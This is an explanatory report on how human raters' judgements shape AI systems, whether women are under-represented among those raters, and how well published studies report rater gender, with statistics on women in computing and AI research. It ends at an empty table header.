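# Gender Imbalance in Computing and Who Evaluates AI Systems

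## How do human judgements shape AI systems, and where could a gender gap enter?

Human evaluation is the use of people's judgements to build and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers ask people to judge qualities that computers cannot readily measure, such as whether a reply is polite, funny or insulting. An evaluator is a person who judges the output of an AI system, for example by scoring a chatbot's reply or choosing the better of two. An annotator is a person who labels data, such as marking a comment as offensive, so that developers can train or test a system on it. A panel is the group of people whose judgements a study or dataset combines.

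Men outnumber women in computer science, and computer scientists organise many of the panels that judge AI output. This raises the worry that men's judgements count for more than women's in what AI systems learn and in how researchers rank them. Whether the worry is justified depends on how people's judgements enter a system.

### Labelling, scoring and training

Suppose five people rate a chatbot's answer to a rude question for toxicity, meaning language that is disrespectful, threatening or abusive. Their scale runs from 1 ("not at all toxic") to 5 ("extremely toxic"). Three men give the answer 1, 2 and 2, and two women give it 3 and 4. Annotators used the same scale for a real dataset of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. According to *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), about 52% of the dataset's labels are "not at all toxic" and 6% are "extremely toxic".

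A developer building a toxicity filter needs labelled examples to train it, and usually wants one label per example. This aggregate label is the single score or category produced by combining the ratings. Averaging the panel's five ratings gives 2.4. If a majority vote is used instead, and 3 and above counts as toxic, the panel splits three to two and the label is "not toxic". A filter trained on this label gets no information that two of the five people disagreed. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, describes majority voting as a common practice that assumes a "single ground truth", an assumption researchers increasingly dispute.

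Researchers can also use the same ratings to compare systems. If the panel rates a few hundred answers from each of two chatbots, and one averages 2.4 and the other 2.1, the researchers report the second as less toxic. Human evaluation is routine in this field. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 61 people who build or study text-generating systems, and 89% said they always or often used some form of it. The forms varied widely: 77% regularly read through outputs themselves, 34% paid crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for a fee), 30% ran evaluations with users of a deployed system and 25% sought out experts. The survey predates the current chatbots and its sample leaned towards researchers, so the percentages are a rough guide to habits at the time.

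Preference training adjusts a model to produce outputs like those evaluators rated higher. If the panel gave a second possible answer to the rude question an average of 1.6, the developer would have a preferred answer and a rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate program that predicts how much evaluators would like an answer, and then tunes the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and uses the pairs to make preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. With either method, the panel's preferences shape how the chatbot behaves towards everyone who uses it.

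For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid participants for online research. Each person rated five chatbot answers on gender-related topics, using five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings. An average of 3.1 people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. Disagreement is therefore normal in this kind of data, and someone has to decide how to handle it.

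### Four claims, each of which can fail

Loakman, Maladry and Lin (2023), in *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot*, draw a line from men's dominance of computer science to AI research that leaves out people whom the technology will affect. Spelled out in full, the argument needs four claims:

1. Women are under-represented in computing.
2. Panels inherit that imbalance.
3. Women and men rate the same output differently.
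4. The difference survives aggregation and reaches published results or trained models.

The claim about computing is the easiest to check because it only requires counting, although the answer depends on whether one counts students, software engineers or authors of AI papers.

It is much less certain that a panel of evaluators will inherit computing's gender imbalance, because that depends on the recruitment channel, or how researchers find the panel. A team that judges its own system's outputs, or asks the people in the next office, has a convenience sample, meaning a panel of whoever was easy to reach. Such a panel will probably resemble the laboratory. A team that recruits online draws on a different pool and can set quotas. Ali and colleagues aimed for gender balance and recruited 549 participants who use "she" and 510 who use "he". A panel can therefore be balanced even when computing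 is mostly male. It can also lean male or female for reasons unrelated to computer science.

The claim about ratings concerns the rating gap, the average difference between men's and women's ratings of the same items. Ratings can still vary widely within each group. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity among the women in their study and among the men. Both groups scored 0.38 on an index where 1 means full agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so neither was close to a shared view. Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring an individual's judgement from a group's average, and they note that the influence of demographic traits varies with the task. A gap found for hate speech is therefore weak evidence of a gap in, say, judgements of word similarity.

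A real gender gap in ratings may disappear when the ratings are combined, before it affects anything. In the invented panel, replacing one of the men who gave a 2 with a woman who gives a 3 raises the average only from 2.4 to 2.6, but it flips the majority vote from "not toxic" to "toxic". This is a composition effect, a change in the combined result that comes from the share of men and women on the panel, and here its size depends heavily on the method of aggregation. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) make the related point that a majority vote can exclude a minority's opinion altogether, whereas averaging only weakens it.

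If changing the panel raises every answer's average toxicity rating by the same 0.2, both chatbots look slightly more toxic but their ranking stays the same. Preference training is also unaffected, because a uniformly harsher panel still prefers the same answer in each pair. A rating gap can alter a ranking or a trained model only if women and men differ about which outputs are worse, not just in how strict they are overall. A study that reports only an average gap does not show whether they differ in this way.

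Combining ratings by majority vote discards information that can change what a model learns. Ali and colleagues trained some models on every individual rating and others on majority-vote labels, and the reduction in toxicity was about 53% larger with the individual ratings. Averaged ratings did nearly as well as the full set, even though they also leave a single label per answer, so the discarded disagreement is a more likely explanation than the larger number of training examples. The comparison covers disagreement from any source, so it does not by itself show that gender matters.

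### Why a panel's make-up might matter

People who object to an unbalanced panel may have quite different complaints in mind, and the complaints do not all need the same evidence.

One complaint about unrepresentative panels is that their scores can be inaccurate. A toxicity score is meant to reflect how the system's future users, or the people it talks about, would react, so the score is wrong if the panel reacts differently from them. In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) call this the instrumental value of representation. A test that covers the relevant groups exposes failures that a narrower test would miss, and a narrow test can produce artificially high scores. They add that "representative" means little without specifying of what and of whom. Their example is a filter for hate speech in Portuguese. A random sample of online posts would come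 overwhelmingly from Brazil and could miss failures in Angola or Mozambique, so the right sample may differ greatly from population shares. Their argument is about test data, but it also applies to panels. An equal split of women and men is a sensible default for a general-purpose chatbot. For a tool that detects harassment of women journalists, it would be reasonable to ask women journalists, as one research team did. This complaint applies to an all-male panel only if women would have rated differently and the difference would remain after the ratings were aggregated.

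Fairness is a separate reason to include women on rating panels, and it applies even if women and men rate identically. If women and men always voted alike, taking the vote away from women would not change any election result, but it would still wrong them, because they have a claim to take part in decisions that bind them. A similar argument applies to panels whose ratings settle what a widely used system treats as offensive or acceptable. Bergman and colleagues describe representation as something "people may claim a right to", apart from any gain in performance. Fazelpour and Fleisher likewise hold that the integrity of the development process is valuable "in its own right", and they count the inclusion of diverse perspectives as part of procedural fairness.

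The strength of the fairness argument is disputed. Rating chatbot answers for a few dollars is very different from voting, and two women on a panel of five have no mandate from women in general. Bergman and colleagues concede much of this, calling representation as data the "bare-minimum" because it gives people no control over what a system is for or whether anyone should build it. The argument is strongest where a panel's judgements set a standard that others must live with, and weak where the panel is checking facts, such as a date in a summary.

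The remaining complaint is about replicability, meaning whether another team could repeat a study and get the same result. Loakman and colleagues raise it for computer-generated humour, irony and sarcasm, where raters may react differently to a joke at men's expense. If one team's panel is mostly men and another's is mostly women, and neither team reports this, nobody can tell whether a difference between their results comes from the systems or from the raters. Replicability therefore requires a description of the panel, and a fully described all-male panel is easier to replicate than a balanced one that researchers do not describe at all. Since researchers cannot know in advance which traits will matter, there is a case for recording gender even where nobody expects a gap.

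### Does the task have a correct answer?

The meaning of a difference between women's and men's ratings depends on whether the question has a correct answer. If evaluators are checking a chatbot's claim that a train leaves at 9:40, the timetable settles the matter. A gender difference would mean that one group was making more errors, and the remedy would be better instructions or checking. Whether a joke is offensive has no correct answer of this kind, so a difference may reflect how people react, which is what the study set out to measure.

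Many tasks fall between these cases, and developers can move them toward either one. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which invites annotators to give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a written rule. The researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful had an agreement score of 0.20, on an index that again runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The group given detailed guidelines scored 0.78. The group given only a short definition of hate speech scored 0.15, so a standard raised agreement only when it was spelled out in detail.

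The experiment compared instructions rather than genders, but it suggests that detailed guidelines leave less room for personal differences, including any between women and men. Somebody must still decide which view of hatefulness the guidelines will contain, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this step can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. When guidelines are strict, the make-up of the group that writes them may therefore matter more than that of the group that applies them.

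Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that diversity matters for complex factual tasks as well as matters of taste, because people with different experience bring different evidence and catch different errors. That is plausible for work such as finding a system's hidden faults. But it is an argument for varied knowledge, and they distinguish membership of a group from the insight that sometimes comes with it. A panel with equal numbers of women and men could still have a narrow range of knowledge if all its members were software engineers.

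### How studies record gender

All of this depends on researchers knowing who is on the panel, and often they do not. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, only 30% of practitioners who used crowdsourcing said they always or often had demographic information about the judges.

In studies that do record gender, participants usually report it themselves, and the analysis often uses only two categories even if the questionnaire offered more. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of harm ratings for AI-generated images, compares men with women within combinations of three age groups, five ethnic groups and the topic of the image. Ali and colleagues asked for pronouns, which are an imperfect stand-in for gender. Eighteen people chose "they" and 18 declined to answer, but when the researchers trained models on feedback from different genders, they compared only female with male.

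The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose people's average ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one point. With 549 women, the margin of error around the group's average is about 0.08 of a point. With 18 non-binary people it is about 0.46, nearly half a step on a five-point scale, which is too large to detect a modest gap. Splitting those 18 by age or ethnicity leaves almost nobody in each group. A study would have to deliberately recruit non-binary people well beyond their share of the population to produce useful findings about them.

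Recruiting more people would not solve every problem. Bergman and colleagues list gender identity among the traits that are fluid or contested and that a dataset may be unable to capture meaningfully. They also point out that being represented in data typically means being observed, which some communities have good reason to refuse. Most of the evidence on rating gaps therefore compares women with men, and a finding of no difference between those two groups cannot be extended to anyone else.

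## How large is the gender gap in computing, AI and scientific research?

Women make up about a quarter of the people who study computer science, publish AI research or start AI jobs in the countries with good data. They make up closer to a third of researchers across all fields, and about one in eight of the top executives in charge of AI at AI companies. These figures describe different groups in different years, so a difference of a few percentage points between two of them may come from the definitions alone.

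### Students and graduates

The Taulbee Survey counts students each year in North American computing departments that award doctorates. The Computing Research Association's *Bachelor's Programs*, the survey's undergraduate section, reports that women made up 24.4% of computer science undergraduates in the 2024–25 academic year and earned 25.1% of the bachelor's degrees. The association's *Doctoral Programs* lists 414 women among 1,757 new computer science PhDs, or 23.6%. These percentages exclude students whose gender the departments did not know.

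The share of women differs considerably between neighbouring fields. Women were 18.5% of undergraduates in computer engineering but 32.0% in information programmes, and 51.6% of doctoral students in information. Two university groups that both work on AI can therefore have very different gender balances among the colleagues they ask to rate a system's output.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives a broader count. In fields related to AI software, women earned 27% of US bachelor's degrees, 36% of master's degrees and 31% of PhDs in 2024. In fields related to AI hardware, the shares were 21%, 27% and 24%. The software group includes applied mathematics as well as programming, which may be one reason its PhD figure is higher than Taulbee's. Women earn nearly 60% of all US degrees, so the shortage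 is specific to these subjects.

In the European Union, women made up 21.4% of new doctoral graduates in information and communication technologies, according to the European Commission's *She Figures 2024* (2025), a statistical report on women in research.

The gap has been both wider and narrower than it is now. Fortune's *The number of women entering computing took a nosedive* (2015) puts women's share of US computer science bachelor's degrees at 10% to 15% before 1970, 37% by the early 1980s and 18% in 2013. The current Taulbee figure of 25.1% suggests a partial recovery, but it covers only departments that award doctorates and includes Canada, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

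### Are women leaving computing faster than men?

Computing enrolment in the United States is now falling, and the early evidence is that women's numbers fell somewhat faster than men's. To measure trends, the Computing Research Association follows 83 departments that reported every year. In that group, women's share of computer science undergraduates rose from 20.7% in 2020 to 23.3% in 2024. A year later the number of women had dropped by 6%, against 4.1% for all students. If the proportion of students with unknown gender held steady, the number of men fell by about 3.5% and women's share slipped to about 22.8%. (The 24.4% given above comes from a larger set of departments, so putting it next to the 23.3% would wrongly suggest a rise.)

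The figures for new doctoral students are harder to interpret. The total number of entrants fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025, and the Computing Research Association writes that women's share "has declined in CS by 22%". Taken literally, this means women's share fell from about 31% of entrants to the current 24%, which is hard to reconcile with their 25% share of all doctoral students. The association probably means that the number of women fell by 22%, which would lower their share by about two points. Departments also reported 13.1% more entrants of unknown gender, but that increase looks too small to explain most of the fall.

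Master's programmes may matter more. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that total enrolment in computer science master's degrees fell by roughly 26% in 2025, and lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes. Women's share of AI software degrees is highest at master's level, where 67% of graduates come from abroad. If master's programmes shrink faster than other programmes, women's overall share can fall even when women and men leave each programme at the same rate.

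These comparisons do not include the steepest declines, which are more recent. The undergraduate totals are for 2024–25. Computing enrolment fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% in four-year colleges, 12.3% in two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), but its published highlights do not separate women from men. One year of modestly faster decline is not enough to establish a trend.

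### Who publishes AI research?

For research output, Stanford HAI uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies AI authors and inventors from their public work, such as papers, datasets and models. In 2025, women's share of these authors and inventors ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia. It was 27.7% in the United States, 28.0% in India, 27.4% in the United Kingdom and 21.8% in Germany. The average across all 21 countries, weighted by their number of authors and inventors, is about 26.5%. This is not a world figure, because the data exclude China, which publishes more AI research than any other country. In almost every country covered, women's share has barely changed since 2010, although the field has grown enormously.

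Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with text and speech, run many of the studies in which people rate a system's output. *Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research* (Mohammad, 2020) estimated that women were about 29% of first authors on NLP papers from 1965 to 2019, with no improvement since the mid-2000s. In the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, 67% of respondents were men and 25% were women. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, last published membership figures for 2017, when 24% of members were women.

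These totals combine topics with very different gender gaps. For *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, Tint (2026) searched the ACL's online archive for 15 keywords and recorded the gender of the 50 authors the search engine ranked highest for each, 750 in all.

| Topic | Women among the top 50 authors |
|---|---|
| Bias | 40% |
| Question answering | 40% |
| Ethics | 34% |
| Fairness | 30% |
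| Language models | 22% |
| Neural networks; sentiment analysis; segmentation | 20% each |
| Optimisation; word embeddings | 18% each |
| Entity recognition | 14% |
| Machine translation; relation extraction | 12% each |
| Semantic parsing | 10% |
| Speech recognition | 8% |

Women made up an average of about 35% of the people listed for bias, fairness and ethics, and 18% of those listed for the twelve technical topics. The figures for single topics are rough. Even if each list were a random sample, a share of 20% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, and the 8% for speech recognition represents only four women. The 17-point difference between the two averages is much more reliable, with a margin of about 8 points. However, the lists are not random samples. They come from a search engine that favours people who publish often, so they probably over-represent established researchers.

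Question answering is also an exception, since it is a technical topic with as many women as bias research. Tint suggests several reasons for the general pattern, including self-selection, a more welcoming climate in fairness research and existing role models, but did not test any of them. An average for the whole field is a poor guide to any one laboratory, because researchers who study unfairness in AI tend to have more female colleagues than those who build translation or speech systems.

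### Jobs and leadership

Women made up 26% of people hired into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with half of those hired into other occupations, according to a LinkedIn analysis of its members' profiles reported in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). For "member of technical staff", a common title for researchers and engineers at AI laboratories, the figure was 18%.

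Data annotators, by contrast, were split about evenly between women and men. Their median pay was $51,000, compared with $223,000 for members of technical staff. So the people who label data may be evenly split by gender even where the engineers who use the labels are mostly men. However, LinkedIn counts only people with profiles on its site, and many who label data through outsourcing firms or as occasional online work may not list that work there.

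LinkedIn also compared companies in 27 countries and found that women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% elsewhere, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. LinkedIn counts a company as an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs are explicitly AI-related, according to the journalist Josie Cox in *The Persistent*. At AI companies, women held 29% of entry-level AI jobs but only 13% of executive AI roles.

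Several gaps contribute to women's low share of top jobs, according to LinkedIn figures reported by CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers. Women's share is about ten points lower in AI roles than in other roles, about five points lower at AI companies than at other companies, and about 15 points lower among top executives than in the jobs below them. Today's executives entered the workforce years ago, so we cannot use the drop from 29% to 13% to predict how many of today's female entrants will reach the top.

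### Researchers in all fields

Women were 31.1% of the world's researchers in 2022, up from 29.4% in 2012, according to UNESCO figures in Down To Earth's *Women in science*. At that pace, parity would take more than a century. Women's share is a quarter or less in engineering and technology and close to half in the social sciences and humanities.

Women make up 34% of researchers in the European Union, according to Gender a věda's *Warning Sign for European Research and Innovation*, which cites *She Figures 2024*. The share varies widely by employer. In 2021, women were 43.9% of researchers in higher education and 45.2% in government, but 22.4% in business, according to the European Commission. Companies now produce most leading AI systems, and Stanford HAI attributes 91.6% of the notable models of 2025 to industry alone. The European business figure is only a loose guide to AI firms because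 it includes researchers at drug and car companies, but the LinkedIn data are consistent with it.

### Why published shares differ

Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from different definitions of who works in the field. Women held 52.5% of science and technology jobs in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office (ERA Portal Austria, *Women account for 53% of workforce in science and technology*, 2026). But most of the 81.6 million people in that category do not do research, and women remain a minority of its scientists and engineers.

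The term "AI worker" can be defined just as broadly or narrowly. Suppose a company employs 1,000 engineers, of whom 18% are women, and 200 annotators, of whom half are women. Women make up 18% of its AI workforce if only engineers count, and 23% if annotators are included. The company could report either figure without misleading anyone, provided it stated its definition.

International comparisons are also complicated by differences in how countries count researchers. UNESCO notes that most of its national figures for 2021 are headcounts, while those for Congo, India and Israel use full-time equivalents, in which two half-time researchers count as one person. If a laboratory has 60 men and 40 women, all full-time except for ten women who work half-time, women are 40% of the headcount but 37% of the full-time equivalents. The figures for China and Israel also cover all research and development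 staff, not only researchers.

Departments in the Taulbee Survey did not know the gender of 19,591 of their 169,528 computer science undergraduates, about 12%. Women made up 24.4% of the rest. Their share of all the undergraduates would be 21.6% if every student of unknown gender were a man, and 27.4% if half were women.

### Inferring gender from names

Universities can often take a student's gender from their records. Researchers with a long list of authors usually have only names, so many large studies infer gender from first names. They look up each name in a source such as birth records, which show how often parents gave it to girls and to boys. If at least 95% of people called Emily are female, for example, the study counts every Emily as a woman. Studies label names that fall short of the threshold "unknown" and usually leave them out of the final percentage. Mohammad combined this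 approach with an existing list of authors whose gender people had checked by hand.

Inferring gender from a name works poorly for some groups of names. Andrea is usually a man in Italy and a woman in the United States, so the result depends on which country's birth records the researcher uses. Chinese names often lose their clues to gender when written in the Latin alphabet. Authors who publish under initials give no first name to look up. The method also has no category for non-binary people, and it miscounts anyone whose gender differs from the one usually associated with their name.

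Leaving out authors whose names the method can't classify biases the result if the share of women among them differs from the share among the rest. For example, if the method can classify 600 of 1,000 authors and 25% of those 600 are women, the study will report 25%. But if women are 35% of the other 400, the true share is 29%. This can easily happen in a field as international as AI, because the method fails more often on names from some countries than others.

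Errors among the classified names also bias the estimate. In a mostly male field, they make the gap look smaller than it is, even when the method misclassifies women and men at the same rate. If a field is 20% female and the method gets 5% of women and 5% of men wrong, the measured share of women will be 23%, because there are four times as many men to misclassify.

For these reasons, Tint did not infer gender from names and instead looked for the pronouns people used on their own websites, university pages and professional profiles. Only one of the 750 authors remained unknown. This method is slow, which helps explain the small sample. Pronouns on a professional page also may not match how someone identifies in private, and the archive may fail to link the papers of transgender authors who have published under two names. In the AI Index data on authors and inventors, "male" and "female"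 add up to 100% in every country. Zeki must therefore have either assigned a gender to people it was unsure about or left them out, and either choice could shift the figures by a few percentage points.

These problems are unlikely to overturn the main result, because university records, job profiles, hand-checked pronouns and membership lists have different weaknesses and all show a large majority of men in computing and AI. But the problems do make it unwise to read much into small differences, such as 25% in one survey and 29% in another.

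### Women as researchers and women as research participants

The figures so far count women who do technical or scientific work. Women can also be missing from the groups that researchers study. This is a separate problem, except when researchers rate their own system's output, because they are then also the participants.

*Gender bias in research* (Holdcroft, 2007), a short editorial, argues that medical studies often neglect sex differences in their design and analysis, so doctors may apply findings from one sex to both. It supports a general warning about unrepresentative samples, but it does not report how many women take part in AI studies.

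*Men and women differ in their perception of gender bias in research institutions* (García-González, Forcén and Jimenez-Sanchez, 2019) surveyed researchers working in Spain about equality in their workplaces. Women perceived more inequality than men did, at both junior and senior levels. The survey is evidence about how scientists experience their careers, not about whether studies recruit enough women as participants.

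## Who evaluates AI systems, and do studies report their gender?

Surveys of published work suggest that most studies do not report the gender of the people who judged the AI output. When they do, women usually make up between 43% and 56% of the panel, well above their share of computing. Two small panels fall outside that range, both with a higher share of women. Most of these figures describe people whom researchers paid through an online platform or a contractor. Few figures exist for small groups of colleagues, the panels most likely to resemble a computing department.

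### How often do papers describe their panels?

Loakman and colleagues, who linked men's dominance of computing to the people who take part in AI research, also checked what papers disclose about their evaluators. They searched the main archive of NLP papers for titles from 2018 to 2023 with words related to humour, irony, sarcasm, jokes or puns. Excluding entries to shared tasks, competitions where every team follows the organisers' evaluation procedure, left 135 papers. Most were about detecting this kind of language, but 18 were about generating it, and 17 of those used human evaluators.

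Only seven of the 17 papers gave demographic information about their evaluators. Four reported language proficiency, four reported location or nationality, and one reported education. None reported gender, age or social class. Some disclosures were of little use. One team wrote that it had recruited everyone registered on Prolific as living in a certain country, but removed the country's name. Another said that its two evaluators "had a better understanding of the language and socio-cultural diversities", which could mean that they were native speakers or that they had doctorates in sociology.

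Twelve papers reported how they recruited evaluators, and all of them used crowdsourcing. Nine used Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks), two used Prolific, and one did not name the platform. The other five papers did not report how they recruited evaluators.

These results do not show that the panels were mostly male, because no paper reported gender and none of the known recruitment channels draws on computing departments. A shortage of women among computer scientists would not obviously cause a shortage of women on Mechanical Turk. Loakman and colleagues accept that crowdworkers may differ from the usual social science participants, who tend to be educated people from rich Western democracies. They still expect a biased sample, because researchers have few reliable filters for choosing workers and can collect only limited demographic data. Their worry is reasonable,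 but the bias could favour either gender. If any of the 17 panels consisted of the researchers' own colleagues, it was probably in one of the five papers that named no channel, although nothing in the survey confirms this.

Seventeen papers is also a small number from which to judge a whole field. None of them reported gender, but if they were a random sample of a larger literature, up to about one in six papers in that literature could still report it.

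Disclosure was also patchy in research on offensive language, where an annotator's identity is clearly relevant. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data*, reviewed 63 datasets and found detailed information about the annotators for only 12 (19%). This cannot be compared directly with seven out of 17, because "detailed" is a stricter standard than "any".

Studies often don't report the gender of their panels because nobody asked. For *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues needed datasets that recorded each annotator's gender. They read the papers describing well-known datasets and found that few mentioned demographics. They then emailed the researchers behind 23 papers that had not explicitly ruled out having this information. Sixteen replied, and most said they had neither collected it nor considered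 doing so. A team that recorded gender but left it out of the paper can still publish the figures later, but the information usually can't be recovered if the team never asked.

Biester and colleagues do not treat the omission as careless. Collecting no more personal data than a project needs is responsible practice, and a team labelling word meanings may see no need to record gender. But without that information, nobody can later check whether the dataset under-represents a group.

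Some recent papers describe their raters in detail but omit gender. For *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paid 428 people on Prolific to compare an ordinary chatbot with a system that builds an interactive web page in response to each question. Their account of the evaluation gives the share of raters in each of six age bands, to a tenth of a percentage point, and describes their education, employment, native language and pay. It does not give their gender, although the raters were judging partly subjective qualities such as visual appeal. Another team that recruited on Prolific published its raters' gender, so the information was probably available.

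### Crowdsourcing platforms

The best figures for Mechanical Turk come from two of the four datasets that Biester and colleagues obtained. In one, 196 men and 157 women rated how similar or related pairs of words were. In the other, 282 men and 211 women judged how certain a writer was that a statement was true. Women made up 44% of the first group and 43% of the second, with margins of error of about five and four points. Men were probably a majority of the workers available for these tasks, but a much smaller majority than in computing. A third dataset, in which 1,480 people labelled the sentiment of short texts, was split almost equally between men and women.

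The make-up of a Prolific panel depends partly on what the researchers ask for. Ali and colleagues, for example, recruited a balanced panel. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to chatbots and rate the replies. About 48% were women. The recruits included samples chosen to match the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States.

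*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recruited raters on Prolific to compare human-written and model-written solutions to moral dilemmas. Of the 61 raters, 33 (54%) were women and 28 were men. With so few people, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the figure is weak evidence about the gender balance of Prolific as a whole.

Screening can unintentionally change the gender balance of a panel. Choi and colleagues accepted only native English speakers with a degree, experience of comparing pairs of items and at least five earlier AI evaluation tasks. Chen and colleagues required regular use of AI chatbots and more than 1,000 completed tasks. If men are more likely than women to use chatbots regularly or to take on AI evaluation work, these rules will make a panel more male, even on a platform with equal numbers of each. Neither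 team published the make-up of the pool before and after screening, so the size of any effect is unknown.

### Contracted raters

Companies that build AI systems often pay a contractor to supply raters. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) tested whether training OpenAI's GPT-3 on 80 carefully written answers could change how it handled sensitive topics. The contractor Surge AI chose and trained the raters who judged the results. Of them, 48% were women, 50% were men and 2% gave another answer.

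Even if a pool of raters is balanced, the group that rates each answer may not be. Three people rated each of the model's answers. If Surge AI assigned them at random, about 11% of answers went to three women and about 12% to three men, so nearly a quarter had raters of only one gender. These imbalances tend to even out in an average over hundreds of answers, but they matter to anyone using the score of a single answer.

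The raters in this study also had limited freedom to apply their own values. Solaiman and Dennison wrote a statement of the desired behaviour for each topic, for example that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty. The raters then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the statement. The two researchers mostly decided what counted as a good answer, and they acknowledge that their positions reflect "one cultural lens". The near-equal split among the raters is therefore weak evidence of whose values the model learned.

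OpenAI also used contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT and an early large-scale use of preference training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company hired about 40 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey, in which about 44% said they were women, 50% men and 6% non-binary or other. Because more than half of the workforce did not answer, the true share of women could be anywhere from about 20% to 75%.

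*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures for images. It describes a program that predicts which of two images people will prefer. The annotators were 56% women and 44% men, and included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Between nine and 19 people judged each pair.

That 56% describes only the people who did the new annotation work for Ma and colleagues. Their work supplied roughly 652,000, or 43%, of the about 1.52 million pairs used to train the program. The rest came from earlier datasets and from the choices that users of Midjourney, an image generator, made among its pictures. Each of those sources had its own panel. This kind of reuse is common, so a trained model may depend on several panels even when its developers describe only one.

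### Colleagues, acquaintances and students

The few panels of acquaintances with published gender figures do not reproduce a laboratory's gender balance, even though recruiting people one already knows is the method most likely to do so. One of the datasets that Biester and colleagues studied contains 1,000 news headlines rated for emotions such as anger and joy. Its six annotators, three of them women, were acquaintances of the person who collected the data. That person supplied the annotators' genders instead of the annotators reporting their own.

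For *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers*, Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues (2025) asked 30 volunteers to rate computer-generated conversations in five languages. The researchers contacted 16 of them directly, and the others came through referrals, LinkedIn and a mailing list. Twenty of the volunteers were students. Twenty-one of the 30 (70%) were women, seven were men and two gave another answer.

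Nearly all of that imbalance comes from Arabic, where all 14 raters were women. The 16 people who rated Spanish, Chinese, French or Vietnamese conversations included seven women and seven men, and both of the Vietnamese raters were men. Six of the Arabic raters came through referrals, which may explain why that group had no men, since people often refer their friends.

The overall figure of 70% does not show this problem. The raters gave the best-performing model an average of 4.66 out of 5 in Vietnamese and 4.33 in Arabic. The model may write Vietnamese better than Arabic, the two men may have rated more generously than the 14 women, or speakers of the two languages may use the scale differently. No analysis of these ratings can separate these explanations, because gender and language vary together completely. Comparisons between models within one language are safer, because the same small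 group rated every model.

Choi and colleagues ran a second panel, separate from their Prolific raters, in which people chose the best response to a dilemma. To stop participants from consulting a chatbot, the researchers watched them in person or through a shared screen. The panel had 24 women (77%) and seven men. Members came from 13 countries, and most were in their twenties.

The study compares the choices of participants who chose between two responses with those of participants who chose among four. It reports gender only for the two groups combined. With only seven men in all, one group could have had almost none, so a difference between the groups might come partly from their gender makeup. Readers would need a separate count for each group to check this.

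These three panels show that a convenience sample can have a different gender balance from computing as a whole, but they are far too few to establish that such samples usually have at least as many women as men. Researchers recruit from their own circles, and a university circle can include students of languages, psychology or media. The gender balance therefore depends on who does the recruiting and whom they contact first.

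### Experts and volunteer voters

There seems to be no general figure for the gender balance of experts hired to judge AI output, and a single figure would mean little because the experts come from different professions. A developer might hire nurses to check medical advice, lawyers to check contracts and programmers to check code. Each panel's gender balance would depend first on that of its profession, so computing's imbalance would directly affect panels of programmers but hardly affect panels of nurses.

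Experts can also influence a result without rating much themselves. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images, then accepted only annotators who agreed with the resulting answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The published gender split covers the annotators but not the artists, so a panel that is 56% women could still have been selected by a test that reflects mostly men's judgements, or mostly women's.

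Public leaderboards rely on volunteers. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) wrote that they expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models, but they gave no breakdown by gender. These voters could well be mostly men, especially since nobody recruits them to meet a gender quota, but this is still a guess.

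Product users are volunteers of a similar kind. Someone who picks one of four images generated by Midjourney may not think of this as evaluation, but the choice can become training data for another system, as it did for Ma and colleagues.

### Panels that report gender

The table lists the panels that have published figures and a known recruitment channel or setting, from the lowest share of women to the highest.

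| Panel | How the researchers found people | People | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
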